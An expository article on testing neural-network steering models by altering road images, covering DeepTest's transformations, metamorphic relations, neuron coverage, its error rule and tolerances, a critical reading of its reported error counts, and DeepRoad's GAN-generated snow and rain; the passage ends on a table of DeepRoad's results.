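# Testing Neural-Network Driving Systems with Altered Road Images, and the Coverage Criteria Used

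## The driving networks under test and what software testing lends them

In some experimental cars, a neural network converts images from a camera behind the windscreen into steering angles. One way to look for errors in such a network is to alter an image that a real car recorded, for example by adding fog or darkening the sky, and run the network on the new version. The road still bends the same way, so a large change in the steering angle counts as an error. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) automated this procedure in a tool called DeepTest, and later tools have varied every part of it.

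Two ideas in the procedure come from ordinary software testing. One is a way to recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one, and the other is measuring how much of a program the tests exercise.

### From camera image to steering angle

A steering model is a neural network that takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. The idea goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA that has been the reference design for the work since 2016. Three cameras filmed the road while a person drove, and the car's internal data network supplied the steering command for each moment. By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. During training, the network computes a command for an image, and the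 training software compares it with the human's command and makes small corrections to the network to bring the two closer together. After training, the model needs only the centre camera. Its output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. This value is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn.

Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car recovering after it has drifted out of position. The NVIDIA team therefore shifted and rotated recorded images to imitate a badly placed car, and labeled each altered image with the steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. Altered images were thus used for training before DeepTest used them for testing, and in NVIDIA's training the correct steering command changed with the image.

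A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, very often one that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Take a neuron with weights 0.4 and −0.1. Inputs of 0.5 and 1.0 give a sum of 0.1, and the activation is 0.1. If a darker image lowers the first input to 0.1, the sum falls to −0.06, the activation is zero, and the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer. A network of two such layers computes

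f(x) = σ(θ₂ · σ(θ₁ · x)),

where x stands for the pixel values, θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two layers and σ for the fixed function. Training sets the weights. No programmer writes them, and nobody can read off from them what the network will do on a wet road.

Most steering models are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. DAVE-2 has a layer that normalises the image, then five convolutional layers, then three ordinary layers that lead to the steering command. It has about 250,000 weights.

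Other models are recurrent. They feed earlier results back into the calculation, so the steering angle depends on previous images as well as the current one. A fair test of a recurrent model has to alter the whole sequence, because fog rarely appears in one frame and vanishes in the next on a real road.

### The Udacity images and the models trained on them

Much of the published evidence comes from one small set of camera images that the online school Udacity released for a public challenge. Entrants had to predict a human driver's steering angle from the images. The score was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and human angles across all images.

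*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) lists five training recordings, 28 minutes in total, on two-lane roads and divided highways, with direct sun, heavy shadow and some very tight turns. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) counts 33,808 training images at 20 per second, which fits that duration. Du and colleagues' figure of 101,397 is three times as high, probably because it includes the left and right cameras. The test set has 5,614 images, or less than five minutes of driving, and the weather is sunny throughout, so anyone testing these models in rain or snow has to create those conditions artificially.

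The steering angles in the collection run from −1 to 1. Tian and colleagues took 1 to mean 25 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues found the unit stated nowhere else and adopted the same reading, with positive values for right turns. Every error that researchers report in degrees for these models on this scale depends on that interpretation.

DeepTest tested three driving networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, all of which placed high in the challenge. The neuron counts below come from Tian and colleagues, who count each convolutional filter and its whole grid of outputs as one neuron.

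| Model | Networks inside | Size | Input for one angle | Place in the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | one convolutional | about 250,000 weights | one image | none (NVIDIA's own research) |
| Rambo | three convolutional, merged at the end | 1,625, 3,801 and 13,473 neurons | differences among three consecutive images | 2nd |
| Chauffeur | one convolutional, one recurrent | 1,427 and 513 neurons | features from the previous 100 images | 3rd |
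| Epoch | one convolutional | 2,500 neurons | one image | 6th |

The models vary in ways their names don't show. Two of Rambo's three networks follow NVIDIA's design. Epoch's makers did not publish its trained weights, so Tian and colleagues trained their own copy from the instructions. Another team's Epoch may behave differently. Measured error can vary even when the weights are published. Chauffeur's official error was 0.058, about 1.5 degrees, but Ul Haq and colleagues measured 0.092, about 2.3 degrees, and attributed the difference to software versions. For comparison, a network that Du and colleagues trained badly had an error of 0.19 on held-out frames, and they judged it hardly better than always predicting zero.

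The DeepTest paper labels Chauffeur's reported error of 0.06 a *mean squared error*, which would imply a typical miss of six degrees. The number matches the challenge's root mean squared error, so the label is probably a mistake.

Udacity also has a driving simulator, in which users steer a car around a track and collect images and steering angles for training. Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017) reported that Udacity had released it as open source. The simulator's computer-generated track is unrelated to the recorded road images of the challenge.

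### When nobody knows the right angle

A test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is right or wrong. For a recorded image, the human driver's steering angle can serve as the oracle, but it is imperfect because people make small steering movements even on a straight road and a car can safely take any of several slightly different angles. An altered image, such as one with fog added, has no recorded angle because nobody drove that road in those conditions. Tian and colleagues point out that writing down the correct angle for every possible image would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. A program that could do so would make the steering model unnecessary. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

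Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round it for ordinary programs. They reused tests that had revealed no error, which testers tend to set aside. The tester changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output, runs the program again, and compares the two outputs. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. The answer is very hard to check in a large network, but the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a program that reports two different distances has a bug.

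*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) gives an even smaller example, the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). Suppose a program returns 0.932 for x = 1.2. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.2 can run the program on π − 1.2, about 1.942, and expect 0.932 again. If the second result is 0.871, at least one of the two is wrong.

The equation is a metamorphic relation: a stated relation between a program's outputs on related inputs, which takes the place of the oracle when the right output is unknown. The first input is the source test case and the changed one the follow-up test case. For steering models the source is a recorded road image, the follow-up is its altered version, and the simplest relation is that the angle should stay about the same. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, show the kind of error this can catch. On one road image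 a DAVE-2 network steered left, correctly. On a slightly darker copy it steered right, towards the guardrail. (Their own tool worked differently, by comparing several networks on the same image.)

Agreement between the two outputs is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that returns zero for every input satisfies the sine relation, and a steering model that always drives straight ahead would pass every test that requires the angle to stay the same. Metamorphic tests therefore supplement the check against human steering angles but cannot replace it.

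*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the function under test, one that every correct version must have. The sine relation meets this definition because it is a theorem. The assumption that a driver would steer the same way in fog is a judgement about roads and drivers, and it holds only within a tolerance that the tester has to choose. So when a steering model breaks the relation, the fault may lie in the model, the altered image or the relation itself.

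### Code coverage, and why it says little here

Testers of ordinary software also want to know what their tests have left out. The usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that run at least once during the tests. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, but a coverage report shows which code the tests never ran. For example, if a program misbehaves only when its input equals one particular number, random tests will almost never enter the branch that contains the faulty lines, and the report will show that branch as unvisited.

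Code coverage gives almost no such information about a neural network. The code of a steering model is a short list of instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same instructions run on different numbers whether the image shows a sunny motorway or a snowbound lane. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but pushed fewer than 10% of the neurons above the team's activation threshold.

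The second figure is the team's proposed replacement, neuron coverage, which counts active neurons much as code coverage counts the lines that have run. A line that has never run certainly holds untested behaviour, because a programmer wrote it to do something, but a neuron with a low activation has still taken part in the calculation, and nobody assigned it a task. Experiments must therefore test whether activating more neurons uncovers more steering errors.

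### Offline and closed-loop testing

Offline testing scores a model's predictions on stored images, usually by how far they are from the steering angles recorded from human drivers. The model's output does not affect the next image.

In closed-loop testing, the model drives a simulated or real vehicle, so each output affects the next input. The tester then judges the vehicle's path, for example by how far it strays from the centre of its lane.

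Ul Haq and colleagues call the second kind "online testing". This term can be confusing because Zhang and colleagues use it for checks on a system already in service, such as comparing two versions on live users.

DeepTest and most of the research that followed it test networks offline, on stored images, which are inexpensive and need no simulator. NVIDIA's engineers had already tested DAVE-2 in a closed loop. Their simulator shifted each new frame of recorded video to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the virtual car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator reset it and counted one human intervention. Only models that did well in simulation were tested in a real car. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads.

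### Driving networks after 2016

According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by mid-2020 NVIDIA's successor network output lane boundaries and a desired trajectory instead of a single steering angle, and a separate control system turned the trajectory into steering. The network still used one front camera, and its best version averaged about 500 km of highway between human takeovers. The team recommended combining it with other sensors and maps. PilotNet was a research system, so it shows where development was heading but is not firm evidence about cars on sale. A relation such as "the angle should not change" has to be restated before it applies to a trajectory, which is a series of positions.

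Commercial robotaxis now carry passengers in the United States and China. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a study with 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker, describes a move from modular systems, in which separate components handle separate tasks, to end-to-end ones. DAVE-2 was also end-to-end in that broad sense, but it only followed a lane and left the speed to other equipment, whereas a robotaxi also has to deal with junctions, pedestrians and other traffic. Results on Rambo, Chauffeur, Epoch and DAVE-2 are direct evidence about small lane-following networks, and applying them to robotaxis requires further argument.

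The carmaker's staff regard the testing of end-to-end systems as unsolved. Five of them rated twelve open questions on a five-point scale, and two questions scored highest, at 4.40 each: how the architecture should change the testing strategy, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. "What coverage metrics can be used?" scored 3.20. Song and colleagues screened 159 papers for the question about completeness and found one that addressed it.

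## How DeepTest goes from a road image to a reported steering error

DeepTest runs a steering model on an altered road image and reports an error if the model's steering angle differs too much from the human driver's at that moment. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) ran this procedure on the steering models Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch and reported 6,339 errors. The count depends heavily on the team's choices, above all on how large a difference they accepted.

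### Seed images and transformations

DeepTest alters recorded images, called seed images, from Udacity's test recording. One experiment used 1,000 seed images picked at random, and two others used 100. Each image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high.

DeepTest uses nine image transformations. The team ran seven simple ones at ten settings each with OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and made the other two, fog and rain, by combining filters in Adobe Photoshop.

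| Transformation | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | adds a number β to every pixel value | β from 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value by α | α from 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Translation | shifts the image sideways and vertically by equal amounts | 10 to 100 pixels, in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
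| Horizontal shear | slants the image | factor −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | turns the image | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Blur | smooths the image with one of four filters | ten filter settings |
| Fog | Photoshop effect | one version |
| Rain | Photoshop effect | one version |

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. Every β in the table is positive and every α is greater than 1, so these settings only brighten an image and cannot imitate dusk or a dark sky. DeepTest would not produce the slightly darker copy that made a DAVE-2 network steer towards the guardrail in Pei and colleagues' example.

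Translation, scaling, shear and rotation are affine transformations, which move pixels around but keep straight lines straight. Each one has a matrix M of two rows and three columns. A pixel x places from the left and y places from the top moves to a new position (x′, y′):

x′ = M₁₁·x + M₁₂·y + M₁₃

y′ = M₂₁·x + M₂₂·y + M₂₃

| Transformation | First row of M | Second row of M |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by tx and ty | 1, 0, tx | 0, 1, ty |
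| Scaling by sx and sy | sx, 0, 0 | 0, sy, 0 |
| Shear by sx and sy | 1, sx, 0 | sy, 1, 0 |
| Rotation by angle q | cos q, −sin q, 0 | sin q, cos q, 0 |

At the largest translation, tx and ty are both 100. A lane marking at (320, 400) moves to (420, 500) and disappears, because the image ends at row 480. At the strongest shear, sx is −1 and sy is 0, so x′ = x − y. The top row of the image stays in place, the bottom row moves almost 480 pixels to the left, and a vertical lamp post leans at 45 degrees. No camera fixed to a windscreen would record such a picture. Smaller translations and shears are easier to defend as the effect of a loose camera mount or a bump in the road.

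Most of the blurring filters replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The simplest one, at its smallest setting, takes the plain average of a three-by-three block. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain by following published Photoshop tutorials for photographers. They warn that these images may not match real weather, which also depends on the sun's position and the size and angle of the raindrops.

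### The search for combinations

A single transformation activates some neurons that the seed image left inactive, and different transformations tend to activate different neurons. DeepTest therefore also combines transformations. There are far too many combinations to try, so the tool decides which altered images to keep using neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image has activated. A neuron is active if its output, scaled by the outputs of its layer, exceeds 0.2. For a convolutional filter, the tool first averages the grid of outputs.

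The search uses the seven simple transformations and works as follows.

1. Put all the seed images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Choose two transformations, each with a random setting. The first comes from a queue of transformations that have already worked on this image, or at random if the queue is empty. The second is always random.
3. Apply both and run the model on the new image.
4. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image activated, keep it as a test, add both transformations to the queue and put the new image on top of the stack.
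5. If it does not, count a failed try. After a fixed number of failures, go on to the image that is now on top of the stack.

This search is greedy, meaning it accepts any immediate gain in coverage and never revisits the choice. Step 4 puts new images back on the stack as starting points. As a side effect, an image can accumulate two transformations, then four, then six. Two successive 30-degree rotations, for example, add up to 60 degrees. The algorithm doesn't check whether the result still looks like a road.

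The next table shows that coverage rose. It compares 100 seed images with two sets of images made from them. The first set contains 7,000 images, each altered by one transformation. The guided search produced the second set, which has only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

| Network | Seed images | Single transformations | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional | 46% | 75% | 88% |
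| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Tian and colleagues summarise this as an average increase of about 100% over the seed images. The five relative increases are 90%, 104%, 47%, 134% and 1%, which average 75%. The average is close to 100% only if Rambo's third network is left out, because the seed images already gave that network almost full coverage. It holds 13,473 of Rambo's 18,899 neurons, so coverage could do little to guide the testing of most of Rambo.

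The comparison leaves out Chauffeur's recurrent network, which outputs the steering angle. In an earlier experiment with single transformations, that network's coverage hardly changed. The team measured how much the sets of neurons activated by two different transformations differed, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The median was 0.53 for Chauffeur's convolutional network and 0.002 for the recurrent one. A recurrent network keeps information from previous images, which makes its coverage harder to raise, and the team left this problem to future work.

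The guided search reached higher coverage than the single transformations with a small fraction of the images, so it is more efficient if the tester's goal is coverage. But the comparison does not show that the guidance was responsible, because the guided images each had at least two transformations and the others had only one. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a third set of images with as many transformations each as the guided ones, but combined at random without checking coverage.

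### Whether coverage follows the steering

The search is useful for finding errors only if activating new neurons tends to produce new steering behaviour. Tian and colleagues tested a weaker form of this idea by computing the Spearman correlation between the coverage of each individual input image and the model's steering angle. Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. The correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch, and the team concluded that coverage is "strongly associated" with the diversity of inputs and outputs.

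Only Epoch's correlation is strong. The other two are statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a trivial correlation is significant. Squaring a correlation of −0.10 gives 0.01, so the ranking of images by coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in their ranking by steering angle.

Epoch's correlation of 0.78 is also hard to interpret. The steering angle is negative to one side and positive to the other, so the correlation means that Epoch activates more neurons the further it steers in one direction. A measure of diversity should respond to sharp turns on both sides. The team also compared the coverage of left and right turns directly and found a negligible difference for Chauffeur and for Rambo as a whole, and a small one for Epoch. None of these figures measures steering errors.

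### The error rule

Requiring the model's angle to stay exactly the same would produce a flood of false alarms, so Tian and colleagues adopted a looser rule. An altered image i passes if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for the seed image, θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. A low value reports many errors, some of them harmless, and a high value misses some real ones.

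The paper presents this as a metamorphic relation, but the model's output on the seed image enters the rule only as part of the average. The rule compares the model's output on the altered image with the human driver's angle, so it needs a human label for every seed image, and testers cannot use it on unlabelled video.

Measuring deviation from the human angle also affects which cases the tool reports. Suppose the human angle is 0 and the rule tolerates a deviation of 0.13. The tool reports an error if the model outputs 0.12 on the seed image and 0.14 on the altered one, a change of only 0.02. It reports nothing if the outputs are −0.12 and 0.12, although the alteration made the model steer to the opposite side. Some images may break the rule even unaltered, because the model already steers badly on them.

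The tolerance also grows with the model's error on the original images. This error is listed as 0.10 for Epoch and 0.05 for Rambo, so Epoch gets a more lenient test, and ranking the models by their error counts is unsafe.

Large geometric changes raise a separate difficulty because they may change the correct steering angle. In *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity's Driving Simulator*, published in Towards Data Science, the developer of the original Epoch entry explains how he dealt with this when training networks on images from the simulator. He shifted images sideways by up to 40 of their 320 pixels and corrected the steering label by slightly less than 0.25 for the largest shifts. DeepTest's largest shift is proportionally bigger, at 100 of 640 pixels, but its rule keeps the original label.

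Tian and colleagues were aware of the problem and gave a rotation of 30 degrees as an example. Their remedy was a filter. For each simple transformation at each setting, they computed the model's mean squared error over all the altered images and kept the setting only if

|MSE(altered) − MSE(original)| ≤ ε.

The filter discards any setting that makes the model's average error much worse, on the assumption that the setting has changed the correct steering. DeepTest therefore counts a failure on a particular image as an error only if the model's average error under that setting is not much worse.

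The filter cannot distinguish an unfair test from a weak model. If a model steered wrongly on every brightened image, its average error would rise, the filter would remove that brightness setting, and DeepTest would report no errors for it. A zero in the results can therefore mean either that the model handled the transformation well or that it failed so often that the filter removed its errors.

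The team did not apply the filter to fog and rain because, they reasoned, a driver should steer the same way in both. Whether fog would have passed the filter depends on which error measure the paper reports. Epoch's listed error was 0.10 on clear images and 0.18 in fog. If these are mean squared errors, as the paper labels them, they differ by 0.08, well above the ε of 0.03 used in the main results, and fog would have failed. If they are root mean squared errors, their squares differ by only about 0.022, and fog would have passed. The team also exempted guided images, because each one combines several transformations and the filter handles only one transformation at a time. These images can include the large rotations that the team had described as untrustworthy.

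### How wide the tolerance is

The tolerance is √(λ × MSE), where MSE is the model's mean squared error. Tian and colleagues list an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur and use λ = 5 in their main results, which gives a tolerance of about 0.55. On their scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, Chauffeur's steering angle can differ from the human driver's by about 13.7 degrees before DeepTest reports an error. If the 0.06 is actually a root mean squared error, the MSE is 0.0036 and the tolerance falls to 0.13, or about 3.4 degrees.

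Chauffeur's 0.06 is a root mean squared error, the measure Udacity used to score the challenge, though Tian and colleagues label it a mean squared error in their table. Du and colleagues calculated that a model that always predicts zero, and so never turns the wheel, has a root mean squared error of 0.2076 on the test set, or a mean squared error of 0.043. If Chauffeur's mean squared error had been 0.06, the third-placed entry would have done worse than that model. Tian and colleagues also list a mean squared error of 0.06 for Rambo, but *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) reports Rambo's final score as a root mean squared error of 0.056. With the label corrected, the rule as Tian and colleagues wrote it allows Chauffeur about 3.4 degrees.

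The software may not have followed the rule as written. If a script used 0.06 in place of the mean squared error, the tolerance it applied was 13.7 degrees, about nine times Chauffeur's typical error.

The published numbers are conflicting evidence about which tolerance the team used. Epoch's listed error in rain is 0.13, and its tolerance under the correct calculation would be 0.22. If its errors followed a normal distribution, roughly 8% of the images would fall outside that tolerance, or nearly 500 if the team added rain to all 5,614 test images. The team reported 64, which suggests a wider tolerance. But the team also reports a mean squared error of 0.41 for the images that broke the rule. If that is another mislabelled root mean squared error, and if it refers to λ = 5, the wide tolerance is impossible, because every such image would have missed by at least 0.5, which is more than 0.41.

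The conversion to degrees is also doubtful. According to the Towards Data Science article, the division by 25 and the limit of 25 degrees apply to data from Udacity's simulator. The road recordings are a separate dataset. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) plots the road labels as steering-wheel angles in radians and restricts the plot to values between −1 and 1, which implies that some labels lie outside that range. Du and colleagues instead describe the labels as 1/r, the measure NVIDIA used for DAVE-2. That cannot be right, because a label of 0.5 would mean a turning radius of two metres, which is too tight for an ordinary car.

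The tolerances are most likely in radians. A tolerance of 0.13 would then be about 8 degrees at the steering wheel. In passenger cars, the steering wheel commonly turns about fifteen times as far as the front wheels, so this would be roughly half a degree at the front wheels. The wide tolerance of 0.55 would be about 31 degrees at the steering wheel and two degrees at the front wheels.

At λ = 5, a correctly calculated tolerance is √5 (about 2.2) times the model's root mean squared error on ordinary images, regardless of the unit used.

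### The reported errors

The main results use λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. The last column shows the number of reports the team judged to be false alarms after looking at the images.

| Model | Simple | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 152 | 650 | 201 | 89 | 1,092 | 26 |
| Epoch | 129 | 64 | 135 | 65 | 393 | 14 |
| Rambo | 49 | 27 | 4,112 | 666 | 4,854 | 90 |
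| All three | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 | 130 |

(The paper's running text swaps the totals for rain and fog. The figures here are those in its tables, which add up.)

Rambo's failures in fog account for 4,112 of the 6,339 reported errors, or almost two thirds. If DeepTest fogged each of the 5,614 test images once, Rambo failed on 73% of them. At 20 images per second, 4,112 images are about three and a half minutes of driving. A failure that lasts this long looks like one general weakness in fog, counted once per image. All other errors total 2,227.

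Rambo's design may explain part of this pattern. Oinar and Kim report that the model converts images to greyscale and works on the differences between consecutive frames. Adding the same brightness to every frame leaves those differences unchanged, except at pixels that reach the maximum value. Rambo has only 15 brightness errors, compared with Chauffeur's 97. Fog reduces the contrast within each frame, which shrinks the differences Rambo depends on. Nobody tested this explanation, and the ε filter may also have removed some of Rambo's brightness errors.

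The choice of λ changes both the total and its make-up. The next table keeps ε at 0.03.

| λ | Simple | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3,464 |

At λ = 1, simple transformations account for more than half of all errors. At λ = 10, almost none of these remain, while fog still produces over 2,800 errors. The error count also depends on the ε filter. With λ = 5, simple transformations yield 95 errors at ε = 0.01 and 641 at ε = 0.05. Tian and colleagues do not base either setting on how far a car can deviate before it leaves its lane, so 6,339 is no more meaningful than the other totals. The fog errors are the most robust finding because they persist when λ is doubled.

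### False alarms

The 130 false alarms are 2% of the 6,339 reports. The rate is low in large part because Rambo's fog images supply most of the reports but only 28 of the false alarms. Without them, the rate is 4.6%. The rate is 8% for simple transformations, and the team rejected 11 of the 27 reports for Rambo in rain as false alarms.

All the authors reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms, but they describe their review as subjective and approximate. They judged their own tool without outside raters or a measured standard for a safe angle. They looked only at reported errors, so the figures don't measure how many real errors the rule missed.

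### What the guided search contributed

DeepTest justifies neuron coverage on the grounds that it leads testers to errors. However, Tian and colleagues compared only the coverage achieved by the guided search and by single transformations. They did not count the errors that an equal number of random combinations would have found.

The published error counts for guided images and simple transformations are not directly comparable, because only the simple transformations went through the ε filter. The guided search produced 1,339 images for the three models, and DeepTest reports 820 errors from guided images, a rate of about 61% if those are the same images. It reports 330 errors from simple transformations, out of tens of thousands of such images. Guided images are also more heavily distorted, which alone could move a model's steering angle further from the human angle, whether or not the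 images activate new neurons.

Of the 6,339 errors DeepTest reported, 5,519 (87%) came from fog, rain and single transformations, which were applied without the coverage-guided search. The paper's table lists 820 errors from images guided by neuron coverage, but its text gives the figure as more than 1,000. A tester using the same transformations and error rule would still have found most of the reported errors without measuring coverage.

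### Retraining with fog and rain

Tian and colleagues also tested whether training on their altered images could improve a model. They added fog and rain to the images of the test recording and retrained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of the altered images. They compared the original and retrained models on the remaining 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images.

| Epoch's error | Original images | Images with fog | Images with rain |
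|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The paper also labels these figures mean squared errors, but for the same reason they are probably root mean squared errors. If so, before retraining, Epoch steered only a little better in fog than a model that always predicts a steering angle of zero, which scores 0.2076 on the challenge's test set.

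Retraining cut the error by 44% in fog and 46% in rain, but the team split the images randomly into training and test sets, which may have inflated these gains. Consecutive images are a twentieth of a second apart and almost identical. A random split puts one in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, so the model was retrained on nearly every stretch of road used to test it, in the same artificial weather. The small gain on the original images could have the same cause. A fairer test would use a separate recording and a different fog effect, both kept out of training. It would also include a model retrained on an equal number of unaltered images from the same road, to separate the effect of the weather from that of the extra data.

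### Limits of the original experiment

Tian and colleagues acknowledged that their transformations do not cover every realistic condition. They tested only steering because the three models control nothing else, but they expected the method to work on models that also brake and accelerate.

DeepTest's abstract states that many of the errors could lead to fatal crashes, but the evidence consists of steering angles predicted for stored images, without driving a real or simulated vehicle. DeepTest scores each image separately, so an image from a deviation lasting a twentieth of a second counts the same as an image from one lasting several seconds. In a moving car, the short deviation might pass unnoticed, while the long one could carry the car out of its lane.

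## Choosing how to change the images

To test how a steering model behaves in snow, a tester can whiten a stored image with a filter, use a neural network to turn dry roads into snowy ones, or change the scenery in a simulator while the model drives. Processing time ranges from well under a hundredth of a second per image to more than two seconds on a powerful graphics card. Fast methods leave out much of what weather does to an image. Elaborate methods produce more convincing images, but they can also move the road or delete a car, in which case a change in steering may be the right response.

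### Filters and geometric changes

DeepTest's simple transformations imitate changes in the camera and the light better than changes in the weather. A brightness shift resembles a different exposure, and blur resembles a dirty or badly focused lens. These transformations need no training data, and anyone can repeat them exactly. A single number controls each one, so a tester can raise the blur step by step and record the level at which the steering starts to deviate.

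Overlays are poor substitutes for real weather. DeepTest's rain is a layer of lines over a sharp picture of a dry road. In *DeepRoad* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues objected that real rain usually wets the windscreen and blurs the view. A drop on the glass also bends the light and hides part of the road until the wiper passes. Wet asphalt reflects the sky and oncoming headlights, and the glare can hide the lane markings. Distant rain merges into a grey haze, while a drop close to the camera leaves a broad smear, so making a realistic overlay would require knowing the distance to everything in the picture.

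A model that passes the overlay test, which draws thin bright lines on the image to imitate rain, may still fail to detect the lane markings on a wet road. If it fails the test, it may have detected the lines as lane markings, which would not happen in real rain. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such images make it hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or from the test.

### Fog from a physical formula

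Daytime fog follows a short formula:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here I is the pixel value in fog, J is its value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance to the object in metres. β sets the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The first term is the object's light after the fog has weakened it, and the second is daylight that the fog scatters into the camera.

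In this example, β is 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, and the fog brightness is 200. In clear air, a white lane marking has a value of 180 and the asphalt beside it has a value of 80.

| | Clear air | Fog, 20 m away | Fog, 100 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of light arriving, t | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Lane marking | 180 | 189 | 199 |
| Asphalt | 80 | 134 | 194 |
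| Difference | 100 | 55 | 5 |

The marking is still easy to see at 20 metres but has almost vanished at 100 metres. A uniform fog filter applies the same t to the whole image, so with t = 0.55 the distant marking would still stand out by 55. The filter therefore leaves the next bend visible when real fog would hide it. Making the filter strong enough to hide the bend would also hide the road just in front of the car.

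Because β has a physical meaning, a tester can report the result as a visibility, for example that the steering stays normal down to 80 metres. The formula needs a distance for every pixel. A simulator has these distances, but for recorded images the tester needs a laser scanner, a second camera or a network that estimates depth. An object with a wrong estimate will look too clear or vanish too early. The formula also assumes uniform fog in daylight. It fades the hard shadows of a sunny seed image but does not remove them as real fog would, so overcast seed images give better results.

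### DeepRoad's snow and rain

Snow changes the road, the trees and the light in different ways, so no comparably short formula turns a dry road into a snowy one. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images.

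Photographs of the same road from the same spot in sun and in snow are rare. DeepRoad relies on an existing system called UNIT, which needs only one pile of sunny images and another of snowy ones. An encoder turns a sunny image into a compact code, and a generator for snowy images turns the code into a picture. Training pursues three aims at once:

- Encoding a sunny image and decoding it as sunny should give back the original.
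- The generated snow should fool the discriminator.
- Translating an image to snow and back again should also give back the original.

The last aim makes the generator less likely to move the road, because the original image would then be harder to recover, but it does not rule this out.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took 1,000 frames from a 29-minute YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from a 69-minute video of hard rain, and removed frames in which wipers crossed the view. Their preprint lists the snow source as a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, and the rain source as a video called "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". DeepRoad's snow images are therefore based on footage from one morning, filmed through one windscreen, and a model that steers well on them may still fail in other snow.

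DeepRoad compares a model's steering angle on the altered image with its angle on the original, so it doesn't need steering angles from human drivers. It tested three models from the Udacity challenge and counted the image pairs whose angles differed by more than a chosen limit.

| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
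| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

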